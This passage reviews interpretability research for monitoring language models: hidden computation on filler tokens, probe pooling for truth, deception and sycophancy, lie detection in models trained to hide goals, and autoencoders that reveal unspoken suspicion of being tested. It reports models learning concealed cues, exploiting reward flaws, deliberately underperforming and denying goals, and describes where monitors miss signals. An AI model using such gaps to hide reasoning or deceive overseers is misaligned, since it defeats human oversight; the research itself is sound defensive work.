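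The next table shows the share of correctly answered questions for which the method found the intermediate value. In two-fact addition, it had to find both numbers. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could make two guesses at the value, or at the pair of numbers in two-fact addition.

| Task | Model | In the top two tokens, no judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
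| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

To check whether the judge's recovery rate of 82% to 94% came from guessing based on the kind of task, Brauer and colleagues gave it the list from a different question. Its accuracy fell to about 1% or less in most tests. They also ran two controls on two-fact addition. When they kept only the numerals in the list, accuracy fell to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.1% for Kimi K2, about the same as with no judge. When they replaced only the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39.2% and 28.2%, respectively.

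The paper concludes that the judge picks out numbers already in the list rather than working them out. That is mostly right, but 39.2% is well above zero. The judge could presumably still read "boron" and supply its atomic number, 5. The element names also came from the activations at the filler tokens, so this is still evidence of what those tokens held.

A real auditor would have less information. The judge was told that the model had been doing a calculation and was asked which two numbers the model was thinking about. The averages came from many questions in an identical format, but a suspicious conversation may have no close match.

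### A second study and a less tidy picture

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler, including counting, animal names and Fibonacci numbers. The models had to multiply two four-digit numbers, evaluate an arithmetic expression with five to seven operations, and count the variables in a piece of code. They report accuracy gains of up to 13 percentage points. With counting as filler, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic. GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either. GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the problems in both tasks without filler, so these tasks are a poor measure of how much the strongest models gain.

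Their results for Claude Opus 4.6 show an apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic, but this figure is inflated. When asked to write filler, the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of outputs. The researchers discarded those outputs, and the problems that remained were probably easier. On Opus 4.5, they could prevent written reasoning by starting the answer for the model, which lowered its accuracy with filler from 67.4% to 57.0%.

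The kind of filler mattered much more than in the other studies. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the kinds that hurt most with no worked examples in the prompt helped most with five or ten. Animal names reduced Qwen3.5-397B's score from 90.6% to almost zero because the model stopped following the answer format and wrote long outputs. Filler can therefore change a model's behaviour without adding useful computation.

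Baherwani and colleagues also looked for where the benefit of filler arises in Qwen3-235B. On the variable-counting task, animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little, so they patched activations from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Patching the whole filler span at any tested layer up to 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, but patching a single position recovered nothing meaningful. A probe on the average activation over the animal names predicted the right count 70% of the time in layer 75, compared with 56% without filler and 20% for guessing. Probing one position revealed no meaningful signal.

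Another experiment suggests that filler can improve accuracy without containing any work on the question. On multiplication with no worked examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. The researchers then blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, so it could not have contained any such work. Accuracy was still 60.7%. They suggest that filler may help here by changing how attention is distributed or where other tokens are positioned.

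### What may reconcile the two studies

The two studies disagree less about single positions than it seems, because neither found one position that carried the whole benefit. Brauer and colleagues needed 12 positions to recover most of the effect of the first number, and their results weakened when a stricter threshold marked fewer positions. Baherwani and colleagues also used a harder test, asking whether patching restored accuracy rather than whether it moved an answer up the ranking. By that standard, even the 12 positions look weak, since they made DeepSeek V3 give the donor's answer in only 4.4% of cases.

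A single position can still be informative in one task and useless in another. The model can retrieve an atomic number as a whole fact, and the number has its own token. A count of variables depends on many places in the code, and the model may never fully form it at any one filler position.

The two patching experiments also changed different things. Brauer and colleagues changed the question while keeping the filler the same, which tests for information about the question. Baherwani and colleagues changed only the filler, which tests why one kind of filler works better than another. Their high recovery in the first layers was almost guaranteed, because replacing the activations there is almost the same as replacing the filler text. The later drop in recovery, to 54% in layer 50 and below zero in layer 70, is more informative. It suggests that later tokens had by then received most of the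 information they use from the filler.

Some gain remained even when the filler could not attend to the question. The most likely explanation is that filler helps in more than one way, and that the mix of effects depends on the model, the task and the prompt. The transplants show that the filler in DeepSeek V3 holds information about the question. In Qwen3-235B, which gains little from counting when it has worked examples, a general effect on attention or position may be enough to explain the small improvement.

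Results from Opus 4.5 are some evidence that the model uses filler tokens to work on the question itself. Putting the filler before the question changed accuracy by only 1.6 points in either direction, while putting it afterwards added 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic, so a longer input is not enough by itself to produce the gain. However, the filler might also help by putting distance between the question and the answer, which would likewise require it to come after the question.

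Finding the numbers in the filler also doesn't prove that filler caused the gain. Two-fact addition improved by only three points in DeepSeek V3, although both numbers were usually recoverable from the dots. For many of those sums, the model probably used the dots for computation it could have done correctly at the answer position without them. Blocking DeepSeek V3's filler from attending to the question would show how much of the gain disappears. The matching test in Qwen3-235B would be a transplant between questions. Neither paper reports these experiments.

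### Computing on filler and hiding information there

A model computes on filler tokens if it uses the activations at those positions to work towards its output. It hides information there if it uses those activations because a monitor can't read them. Computing on filler requires only spare capacity, but hiding information also requires the model to have some reason to avoid the monitor and to choose those positions over others for that reason.

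The experiments show that models can benefit from filler, but not that they would choose to use it to hide their reasoning. In most of them, the researchers put the filler in the prompt, so the model had no choice. Models can also benefit from filler that they write. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, produced the requested filler in 71% of attempts at the equations task, and on those attempts its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with counting. But it was following instructions, because the prompt had shown it examples with filler and told it not to reason in words.

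Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler tokens can help a model satisfy a hidden side-constraint while it does its visible task, but they caution that they have not shown a model evading a monitor in a realistic setting.

Attempts to train models to benefit from filler tokens gave mostly negative results. When Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, it developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, but at the end of training it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Training it to imitate filler written by Opus 4.5 taught it to reproduce the sequences but not to benefit from them. This is unsurprising, because the text of the filler contains none of the computation that Opus 4.5 carried out at those tokens.

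Another experiment trained Qwen3-235B with a reward meant to make it store work on one problem inside its written reasoning about another. The model never learned to do this and exploited loopholes in the reward instead. Under a different reward, which favoured reasoning that misled a weaker model, it learned to use ordinary words such as "however" as private cues about which of its stated conclusions to trust. This was the closest result to learned concealment, but it occurred in readable text and only after training that rewarded it. One model's failure to learn the other behaviours is limited reassurance about other models, especially if a developer trained one against a monitor for much longer.

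Computation over filler tokens is a problem for anyone relying on a model's written reasoning, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything, because the text would still leave out part of how the model reached its answer.

### Why goals are harder to decode than numbers

Brauer and colleagues' tasks suit the logit lens unusually well, because "93" and "boron" are words that the model's output layer can produce. The lens can't show computation in attention patterns or along directions that the output layer ignores, and Brauer and colleagues say that changing the lens would not remove this restriction. A different lens, which estimates how a change in an activation would carry through the later layers, showed the numbers at the same positions and layers, but no more reliably.

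Information in filler tokens can be hard to find even when it is a number. In the equations task, the middle value was among the five highest-ranked numbers in 95% of cases, but the starting value was among them in only 22%. The model needed the starting value to get the answer, but it may have had no reason to copy that value into the filler because it was already in the prompt. The same might happen with a goal stated in a system prompt. The model could attend back to the goal whenever necessary, and the filler might hold only the next step towards it.

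No single word has to appear when a model intends to deceive. Brauer and colleagues think a capable judge could sometimes infer the intention from related tokens, much as it could infer neptunium from "Np" and "Neptune". They could check the judge's guesses about arithmetic against known values, but a list containing "secret", "user" and "avoid" could come from a model planning to deceive someone or from one trying to protect a password. They also name cases they did not test, including goals whose vocabulary never appears, filler the model chooses strategically, and computation trained to look harmless.

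A trained probe would avoid the need for a recognisable word. The probes on Qwen3-235B worked only when they averaged over the whole filler span, so a monitor that sampled a few positions could miss the signal. A monitor that skipped filler because its text is empty could also miss it, and would repeat the choice Bajwa and Poesio made with template tokens. However, the Qwen3-235B probes were trained to predict the number of variables in a piece of code, and every training example had a known answer. A probe for harmful goals would need examples in which researchers know that the model has such a goal while it processes the filler, and neither study includes any.

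## Comparisons of probes that read one position with probes that pool many

Baherwani and colleagues had to average over a whole span of filler to find a signal, while Leong and colleagues needed only one template token. They were looking for different things, so their results don't show how a monitor should pool. Researchers have now compared pooling rules directly for truth, hallucination, deception, sycophancy and preferences. The best rule depends partly on the property, but more on where in the text the evidence for it appears.

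### Truth and sentiment in short texts

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested three rules on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truth, they used questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, each followed by a true or false answer. For sentiment, they used the first 120 words of positive and negative Yelp reviews. They left out the chat template, so the last token belonged to the answer or review. The table gives the AUROC of last-token reading and the change under the other two rules.

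| Property | Model | Last token | Change with max pooling | Change with mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truth | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

Max pooling was worse than reading one position in all six cases. Mean pooling lowered accuracy on truth, though the small loss in Qwen could be due to chance. It scored slightly higher on sentiment, but none of those gains was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

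The causal mask may explain why averaging hurts probes for truth. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have identical activations through the word "is", so averaging over the whole sentence mixes one informative position with several that are the same in both sentences. A review expresses its verdict throughout, so most of its positions are informative. Even so, probes on the last token scored at least 0.968 on reviews, many of which must have been cut off mid-thought. The models had evidently carried the verdict forward to the last token, much as Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment at commas.

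The result for max pooling comes with a caveat that Sadeghi and Becker state themselves. They computed each probe direction from activations at the last token:

$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})$$

Here $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ are the average last-token activations for each class, $\Sigma$ measures the spread within the classes, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the probe corrects for that spread. Max pooling took the dot product of this same $w$ with the activation at every token and kept the highest score. Activations at a comma or in the middle of a name have different averages and spreads from those at the last token, so a token there can score high for reasons unrelated to truth.

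The drop therefore shows that a direction fitted at the last token transfers badly to other tokens. A direction fitted on all tokens might do better, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test one. Their test of mean pooling was fairer, because they refitted the direction on the averaged activations.

Earlier work suggested that evidence about truth is concentrated in a few places. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) cites probing studies that found truthfulness signals at particular layers and token positions. One of them, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad and colleagues, drew attention to exact answer tokens, the tokens that state the answer, such as "Canberra" in "It's Canberra, which lies inland". A last-token probe on that reply works only if the model has carried information about whether the answer is true past the remark about geography.

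The best position to probe may also be just after the answer. Bajwa and Poesio note that Marks and Tegmark read the token after a statement's final word, because the activation at the final word can mostly reflect which word it is.

### Errors in long answers

A long answer can contain many claims, some true and some false, and no single token necessarily summarises them. Fujikawa and Sato tested this with short and long answers. The short answers came from four question-answering benchmarks and averaged 6 to 35 tokens. The long answers had a median length of about 740 tokens, and they counted as hallucinated if at least 10% of the names and other entities checked lacked support in web searches.

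Their own detector learns 256 features $u$ of each token's activation $h_i$ and keeps the highest value of each feature anywhere in the answer:

$$u_i = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h_i), \qquad v_j = \max_i\,(u_i)_j, \qquad \text{score} = w^\top v$$

This differs from taking the highest token score, because each feature's value can come from a different token. One feature might respond to a doubtful date in the second sentence and another to an invented name in the tenth, and the final layer adds up the evidence from both.

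The table compares it with mean pooling of the same kind of features and with HaMI, which scores every token and averages the top 10%. The table also includes two earlier probes that read a fixed position: the last-token probe from Orgad and colleagues and SAPLMA, a classifier by Azaria and Mitchell. The short-answer column averages the four benchmarks.

| Method | Short answers, Llama 3.3 70B | Long answers, Llama 3.3 70B | Long answers, Llama 3.1 8B |
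|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.889 | 0.633 | 0.623 |
| SAPLMA | 0.890 | 0.637 | 0.647 |
| HaMI | 0.876 | 0.665 | 0.711 |
| Mean pooling | 0.879 | 0.739 | 0.759 |
| Max pooling | 0.900 | 0.739 | 0.783 |

For the 70B model, the fixed-position probes came within about one point of the best pooled detector on short answers but fell about ten points behind on long ones. Answer length alone predicted hallucination poorly (AUROC of at most 0.59), so the pooled detectors were not simply measuring length. The definition of the label probably contributes to the gap, because a model could represent each doubtful name where it occurs without needing to keep a count of them at the end.

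The fixed-position probes differ from the pooled ones in architecture as well as in the positions they read. Even with pooling, the detector's AUROC is only 0.739, which means it ranks a hallucinated answer below a sound one about a quarter of the time.

The results on short answers complicate those from TruthfulQA. Mean pooling did slightly worse than the last-token probe on the 70B model, as Sadeghi and Becker's work would suggest, but better on both smaller models, by two to three points on average. One possible reason is that these models wrote their answers freely, so the last token may have come well after the answer.

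Fujikawa and Sato's results also help to explain why max pooling did so badly in Sadeghi and Becker's test, because they suggest that max pooling needs features trained for it. Max pooling over raw activations did worse than mean pooling in nine of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. When Fujikawa and Sato learned the features first and then pooled, max pooling did better in all twelve. On one benchmark with the 70B model, learning the features first raised max pooling's score from 0.880 to 0.937 and barely changed mean pooling's.

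The detector reads every token and updates a running maximum as the model writes, which added a median of only 0.5% to the response time.

### Averaging over the reply and averaging over the prompt

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, reached a similar conclusion about generated text in general. They measured meaning rather than truth, despite the title. They gave Qwen3 14B captions of images and asked it to imagine each scene. They then compared how close the model's activations were for any two captions with how close a vision model placed the two corresponding images. A high score on this comparison means that captions of similar-looking scenes have similar activations.

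The average over 128 generated tokens scored higher than any individual token. Combining the first, middle and last thirds of the reply also beat using any one third, and the same happened with mathematics problems, science questions and descriptions of proteins. Shuffling the captions and images removed the advantage of the average, so averaging raises the score only when there is real content to recover.

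Averaging over the prompt worked about as well as using the best single tokens near its end, and far worse than averaging over the reply (0.184 against 0.410). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask. The representations of early prompt tokens contain no information from the rest of the prompt, so including them dilutes the average. Generated tokens all come after the whole prompt, and each can develop a different part of it.

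This suggests that a monitor should read the end of the prompt and pool over the reply. That is only a rough guide, because a method that summarizes a scene well may not detect lies well. Averaging could easily lose a harmful detail in one sentence, even if it captures the topic very well.

The activations also depend on which model processes the text. When Qwen3 processed replies written by a weaker model, OLMo3 7B, averaging over more tokens first improved the score and then worsened it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later tokens contained claims that conflicted with Qwen3's knowledge, such as that a Dublin power station was in Ontario. A developer who runs probes on a second model because the first one's activations are unavailable may not find the same signal at the same positions.

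### Deception and sycophancy

Before pooling, a researcher has to decide which tokens the probe may score. Bajwa and Poesio call this set the detection mask. The choice matters because some tokens reveal the label. A probe that could score the system prompts in Bajwa and Poesio's deception data might learn to detect the word "deceptive" without learning anything about how the model represents deception.

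One study compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on Llama 3.1 8B. It fitted the last-token and mean-pooling probes in two ways, by logistic regression and as a difference in means. The table shows the best probe on data that differed from the training set.

| Property | Tokens in the mask during training | Best pooling rule | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | the assistant's reply, without its last five words | mean | 0.722 |
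| High stakes | every word of the user's message | mean | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | the whole of the assistant's reply | last token | 0.879 |

On high-stakes conversations, the three probes that used every token scored 0.737 to 0.774, and both last-token probes scored about 0.69. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* had also found that last-token probes did poorly on this task. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole situation, which can emerge over several turns.

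The order reversed for sycophancy, where the two mean-pooled probes came last. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to how the data is built. For instance, a user who claims to be a professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant replies either "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" or the same sentence ending in "Kyrgyzstan". Nearly all of the reply is fixed wording, so averaging dilutes the signal from the one word that differs. The attention probe could learn to give that word more weight. In one example it gave 38% of its weight to the repeated answer word, and on the held-out training data it did about as well as the last-token probes (0.974 against 0.976).

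So the sycophancy result is partly another exact-answer-token result. A real sycophantic reply might praise a bad business plan for three paragraphs, and then there would be no particular reason to probe the last token rather than any other. The probes may also be detecting agreement in general rather than sycophancy. Honest agreement made up 29% of the negative examples, but the researchers did not check how well the probes told it apart from sycophantic agreement.

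For deception, the "last token" is instead the last one the probe can read. The mask stops five words before the end, so this token falls mid-sentence, such as "as" in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The model is unlikely to store a summary there. The choice of layer also slightly favoured mean pooling, since Bajwa and Poesio picked the layer where a mean-pooled probe worked best. Even so, the better last-token probe reached 0.696, close to the 0.722 of the best mean-pooled probe.

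A mask that covers only the reply also leaves out the template tokens just before it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applied the logit lens to a model instructed to lie and found candidate lies, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", at those tokens. The template token that had to come next ranked first only in the final layer. The logit lens can't show that the model used these candidates, but they are a reason to test template tokens before excluding them.

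### When the training prompts matter more than the tokens

The test set affected scores much more than the pooling rule did. On scenarios where only the system prompt separated honest from deceptive examples, as in the training data, all but one of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored above 0.95. On a role-playing set where the answers themselves differed, the best probe scored 0.706.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B to measure how much each design choice matters. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive system prompts used to create the training data, the set of facts in the replies, the layer, and the tokens that the probe averaged over. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

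| Design choice | Share of variance in AUROC, Gemma 2 9B | Share, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The study compared groups of tokens, never one token against many. The groups were the first five or ten tokens of the reply, everything except the last five or ten, and the chat template tokens alone. The replies were also short statements of fact, such as one about blue whales. The share of variance depends on how widely each choice ranges, and the prompts ranged much more widely than the token groups did. The result therefore does not show that position hardly matters, but it is a reason for a developer with limited time to work on the training prompts first. Using only template tokens also made strikingly little difference on average.

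The training prompts determine which kind of deception a probe learns, and no pooling rule can recover a concept that the probe has not learned. With a generic pair ("Pretend you are an honest person" or "a deceptive person"), the probe scored 0.374 on a test of lying under pressure, which is worse than guessing. With prompts about dishonesty under pressure, it scored 0.697. Over ten test sets, the generic probe averaged 0.689 and the best-matching probe for each set averaged 0.797, though the researchers chose those probes after they had the results.

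### Asking a question and reading the answer

A developer can also create a new position where the relevant information should collect. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, add a question to the end of a conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and write the model's answer for it. They run the probe once with "Yes." and once with "No." and subtract:

$$\text{contrast} = s(\text{conversation, question, “Yes.”}) - s(\text{conversation, question, “No.”})$$

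The probe's score $s$ is high when the final answer is false. If the model lied earlier, "Yes." is a second lie and "No." is an admission, so the contrast is positive. The contrast is negative if the model was truthful. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

The probe scores only the added question and answer, so the model in effect does the pooling, using attention to carry any evidence about the earlier reply to those tokens. The question prompts the model to gather that evidence there, which an ordinary last token may not do.

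The method can detect lies that the text doesn't reveal. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested it on eight models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They measured how well it separated a model's false denials of its real goal from its true denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and as low as 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. They present evidence that this model may not believe it has the goal unless the conversation contains an example of the behaviour. Without that belief, its denial would not be a lie by their definition.

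Much of this success may come from asking the question rather than from the probe. A baseline without a probe, which compares how likely the model is to answer "No" or "Yes", did about as well on the hidden goals, with a median of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The question's wording also matters a great deal in small models. In tests of agents that secretly pursued a second task, changing the question moved AUROC by up to 0.33 in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 in versions with 9 billion parameters or more.

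Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared probes that read only the last token of the added answer with probes that read the whole question and answer. On most of the larger models in those agent tests, the probes all scored within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where two probes that read the whole span scored 0.98, while a linear probe and a small neural network at the last token scored 0.89 and 0.94.

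The probes that read more positions are also more complex, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra positions. But size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because one of these two probes has about 5.5 million parameters on Kimi K3, while the last-token network has 11 million. The remaining explanations are that the probes read more tokens, combine the layers jointly, or do both.

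### Why averaging a contrast pair only divides by length

Averaging over positions can cause problems when comparing a "Yes" version of a text with a "No" version. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) describe this problem for truth probes in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They append "Is this claim true?" to a claim, followed by "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other, and train a probe on the difference between the two copies' activations.

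The copies have the same $L$ tokens except for the last. Under the causal mask, their activations are therefore identical at positions 1 to $L-1$, and those terms cancel when one average is subtracted from the other:

$$\bar h^{\text{Yes}} - \bar h^{\text{No}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(h_t^{\text{Yes}} - h_t^{\text{No}}\right) = \frac{h_L^{\text{Yes}} - h_L^{\text{No}}}{L}$$

The mean-pooled difference equals the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens in the text. Gorbett and colleagues confirmed this on real activations. The two differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction (cosine 0.99999), and the ratio of their magnitudes equalled the number of tokens.

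Suppose a probe gives the last-token difference a score of 30 for every true claim and 10 for every false one. Both scores are positive because swapping "Yes" for "No" changes the activation in much the same way whatever the claim.

| Claim | Last-token score | Mean-pooled score, 20 tokens | Mean-pooled score, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| False | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 20 on the last-token score works at both lengths. With mean pooling, the right threshold is 1.0 for 20-token texts and 0.1 for 200-token texts. Using 1.0 for both would label every 200-token claim false, and using 0.1 for both would label every 20-token claim true. AUROC computed within either length is still perfect, so it doesn't reveal the problem. If half of the texts have each length, AUROC over all of them falls to 0.75, because every short false claim scores higher than every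 long true one.

These lengths are realistic. In two of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets, the median prompt had 17 to 20 tokens for simple factual statements and 194 to 196 for film reviews. When they switched from mean pooling to the last token, the AUROC of difference-in-means probes rose by 0.022 on average, and that of logistic regression probes did not change. On the factual statements, the difference-in-means probe classified 66% of claims as true with mean pooling and 55% with the last token.

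Comparing mean and last-token pooling on such pairs also can't show where in a claim the model represents truth, because whatever the earlier positions hold cancels out. The same cancellation occurs when Hollinsworth and colleagues subtract a "No." score from a "Yes." score, but it should do little harm there. Their probes read only the added question and answer, whose length hardly changes between conversations if the question stays the same.

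### Preferences at the turn boundary

When probing for preferences, the choice among neighbouring positions matters very little. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B two tasks and recorded which one each model chose. They used these choices to score how much the model favours each task, then trained linear probes to predict that score from the activations on a prompt containing only that task.

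They tried three positions at the turn boundary: the token that ends the user's turn, the token that names the assistant's role, and the last token before the reply. On Gemma, the correlation between predicted and measured preference differed by no more than about 0.01 across the three. On Qwen, the two later positions were slightly better than the end-of-turn token. Averaging over the words of the task, which they tried only on Gemma, was clearly worse, as Wang and colleagues found for prompts. A preference for a task depends on what the whole request asks for, which is clear only at the end.

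Gilg and colleagues also tested whether Gemma uses what it stores at the end of the turn. They presented the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end-of-turn token and the newline after it from one order into the other. Copying at all layers switched the model's choice in 56.9% of cases. Copying at a single layer switched it more than half the time between layers 28 and 34 and almost never from layer 35 onwards, although a probe could still read preferences in those later layers. Copying only the newline's activations had no effect.

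A follow-up shows that the end-of-turn token holds two kinds of information about the choice. When both prompts contained the same two tasks, copying switched the choice about 84% of the time. The rate fell to about 75% when the researchers changed the labels from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2", and to about 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. The last result suggests that part of the signal encodes only whether the chosen option came first or second. A probe trained on prompts that offer two options could therefore learn the preferred option's position instead of its content, unless its training data varies the order.

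## Studies that explain the activation at every position

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so a probe for harmfulness or preference will miss other information that the activations encode, such as signs that a scenario is staged, if researchers did not think to look for it. Natural language autoencoders describe each activation in ordinary words, so researchers can go through a transcript token by token without choosing a property first.

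### From an activation to words and back

The autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the rhyming couplet consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation. The activation replaces one token's embedding in this prompt, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs, called an explanation. The other, the reconstructor, has to produce the original activation from the explanation alone.

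If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error $\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

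Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each token, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries during reinforcement learning. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so little of the information was in a hidden code.

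### Invented details and repeated claims

Readable explanations can still be false. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation included a chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Broad themes were correct more often than names or quotations, and further training did not make false claims less common.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and checked whether claims made at the final token also appeared at earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, so they put more trust in them. This is plausibly because the verbalizer explains each activation separately. Information that the model represents over several tokens can affect each explanation, while invented details depend partly on chance and tend to change between tokens. But neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer explains them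 all, so a systematic error could also recur.

Relying on repetition also favours information that persists across tokens. In the experiment with the rigged calculator, the references to deception appeared at only one token, so an auditor who kept only repeated claims would have discarded them.

These checks work for claims about the text, because anyone can compare the two. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction can't verify them. They imagine an explanation with two parts, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, in which case the second could be false without lowering the score.

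Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting false claims related to the topic also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. This suggests that the score rises with closeness to the topic, and that true claims score well because they are usually the closest.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some support for this criticism. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. After the first 100 steps, the explanations gradually revealed less about how the model had solved mathematics problems and about when a text was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. The checkable claims became more accurate after a short final phase in which a judge rewarded true claims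 and penalised false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague.

Interventions are a better test than reconstruction. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation changed which numbers Opus 4.6 chose. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the choice, but say it leaves open whether the activation is a belief about rewards or just a representation of the instructions.

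### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

The same dispute affects the method's most prominent use, detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the activations at 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. They counted a transcript as showing suspicion if a grader found suspicion in any of the 50 explanations.

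In one test, the model learned that an engineer called Kyle would shut it down and was having an affair. In the transcript shown, the model declined to blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one explanation of an activation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed suspicion in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Suspicion fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same would happen if the activations only reflected that a prompt looked artificial. The results are therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 distinguishes tests from ordinary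 use, and weaker evidence that it believes it is being tested.

The blackmail test shows that an auditor's findings depend heavily on which tokens they read. The explanations revealed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did. The written suspicion filled a small part of responses that ran to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss it. Even tokens next to the written suspicion had explanations that did not mention it.

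Information about the language of a reply lasted much longer. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model began writing in it. In one, "Russian" appeared in the explanations at positions before the word "vodka" in the prompt. These explanations led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated only the prompts into English.

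In a third case, the result depended on both position and layer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the model that scored its answers, and to hide this. The hidden motive appeared most often in explanations of the activation at the template token "Assistant". It appeared when the autoencoder was applied to a layer just before the middle of the model, but not to a layer two-thirds of the way through.

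### 4.7 million explanations

Explaining one Claude activation takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every position in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied which positions are worth explaining. They generated 4,705,657 explanations, covering every token, including the chat template, in transcripts from Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

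| Dataset | What an auditor is looking for | Models | Explanations | Share about the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | an instruction hidden in the user's data | 4 | 453,210 | 13% to 25% |
| Tensor Trust | an attempt to hijack a model that guards an access code | 4 | 2,187,134 | 68% to 86% |
| Liars' Bench | a lie by the model | 2 | 2,038,629 | 1% to 2% |
| Taboo models | a secret word that the model learned to conceal | 4 | 26,684 | 16% to 30% |

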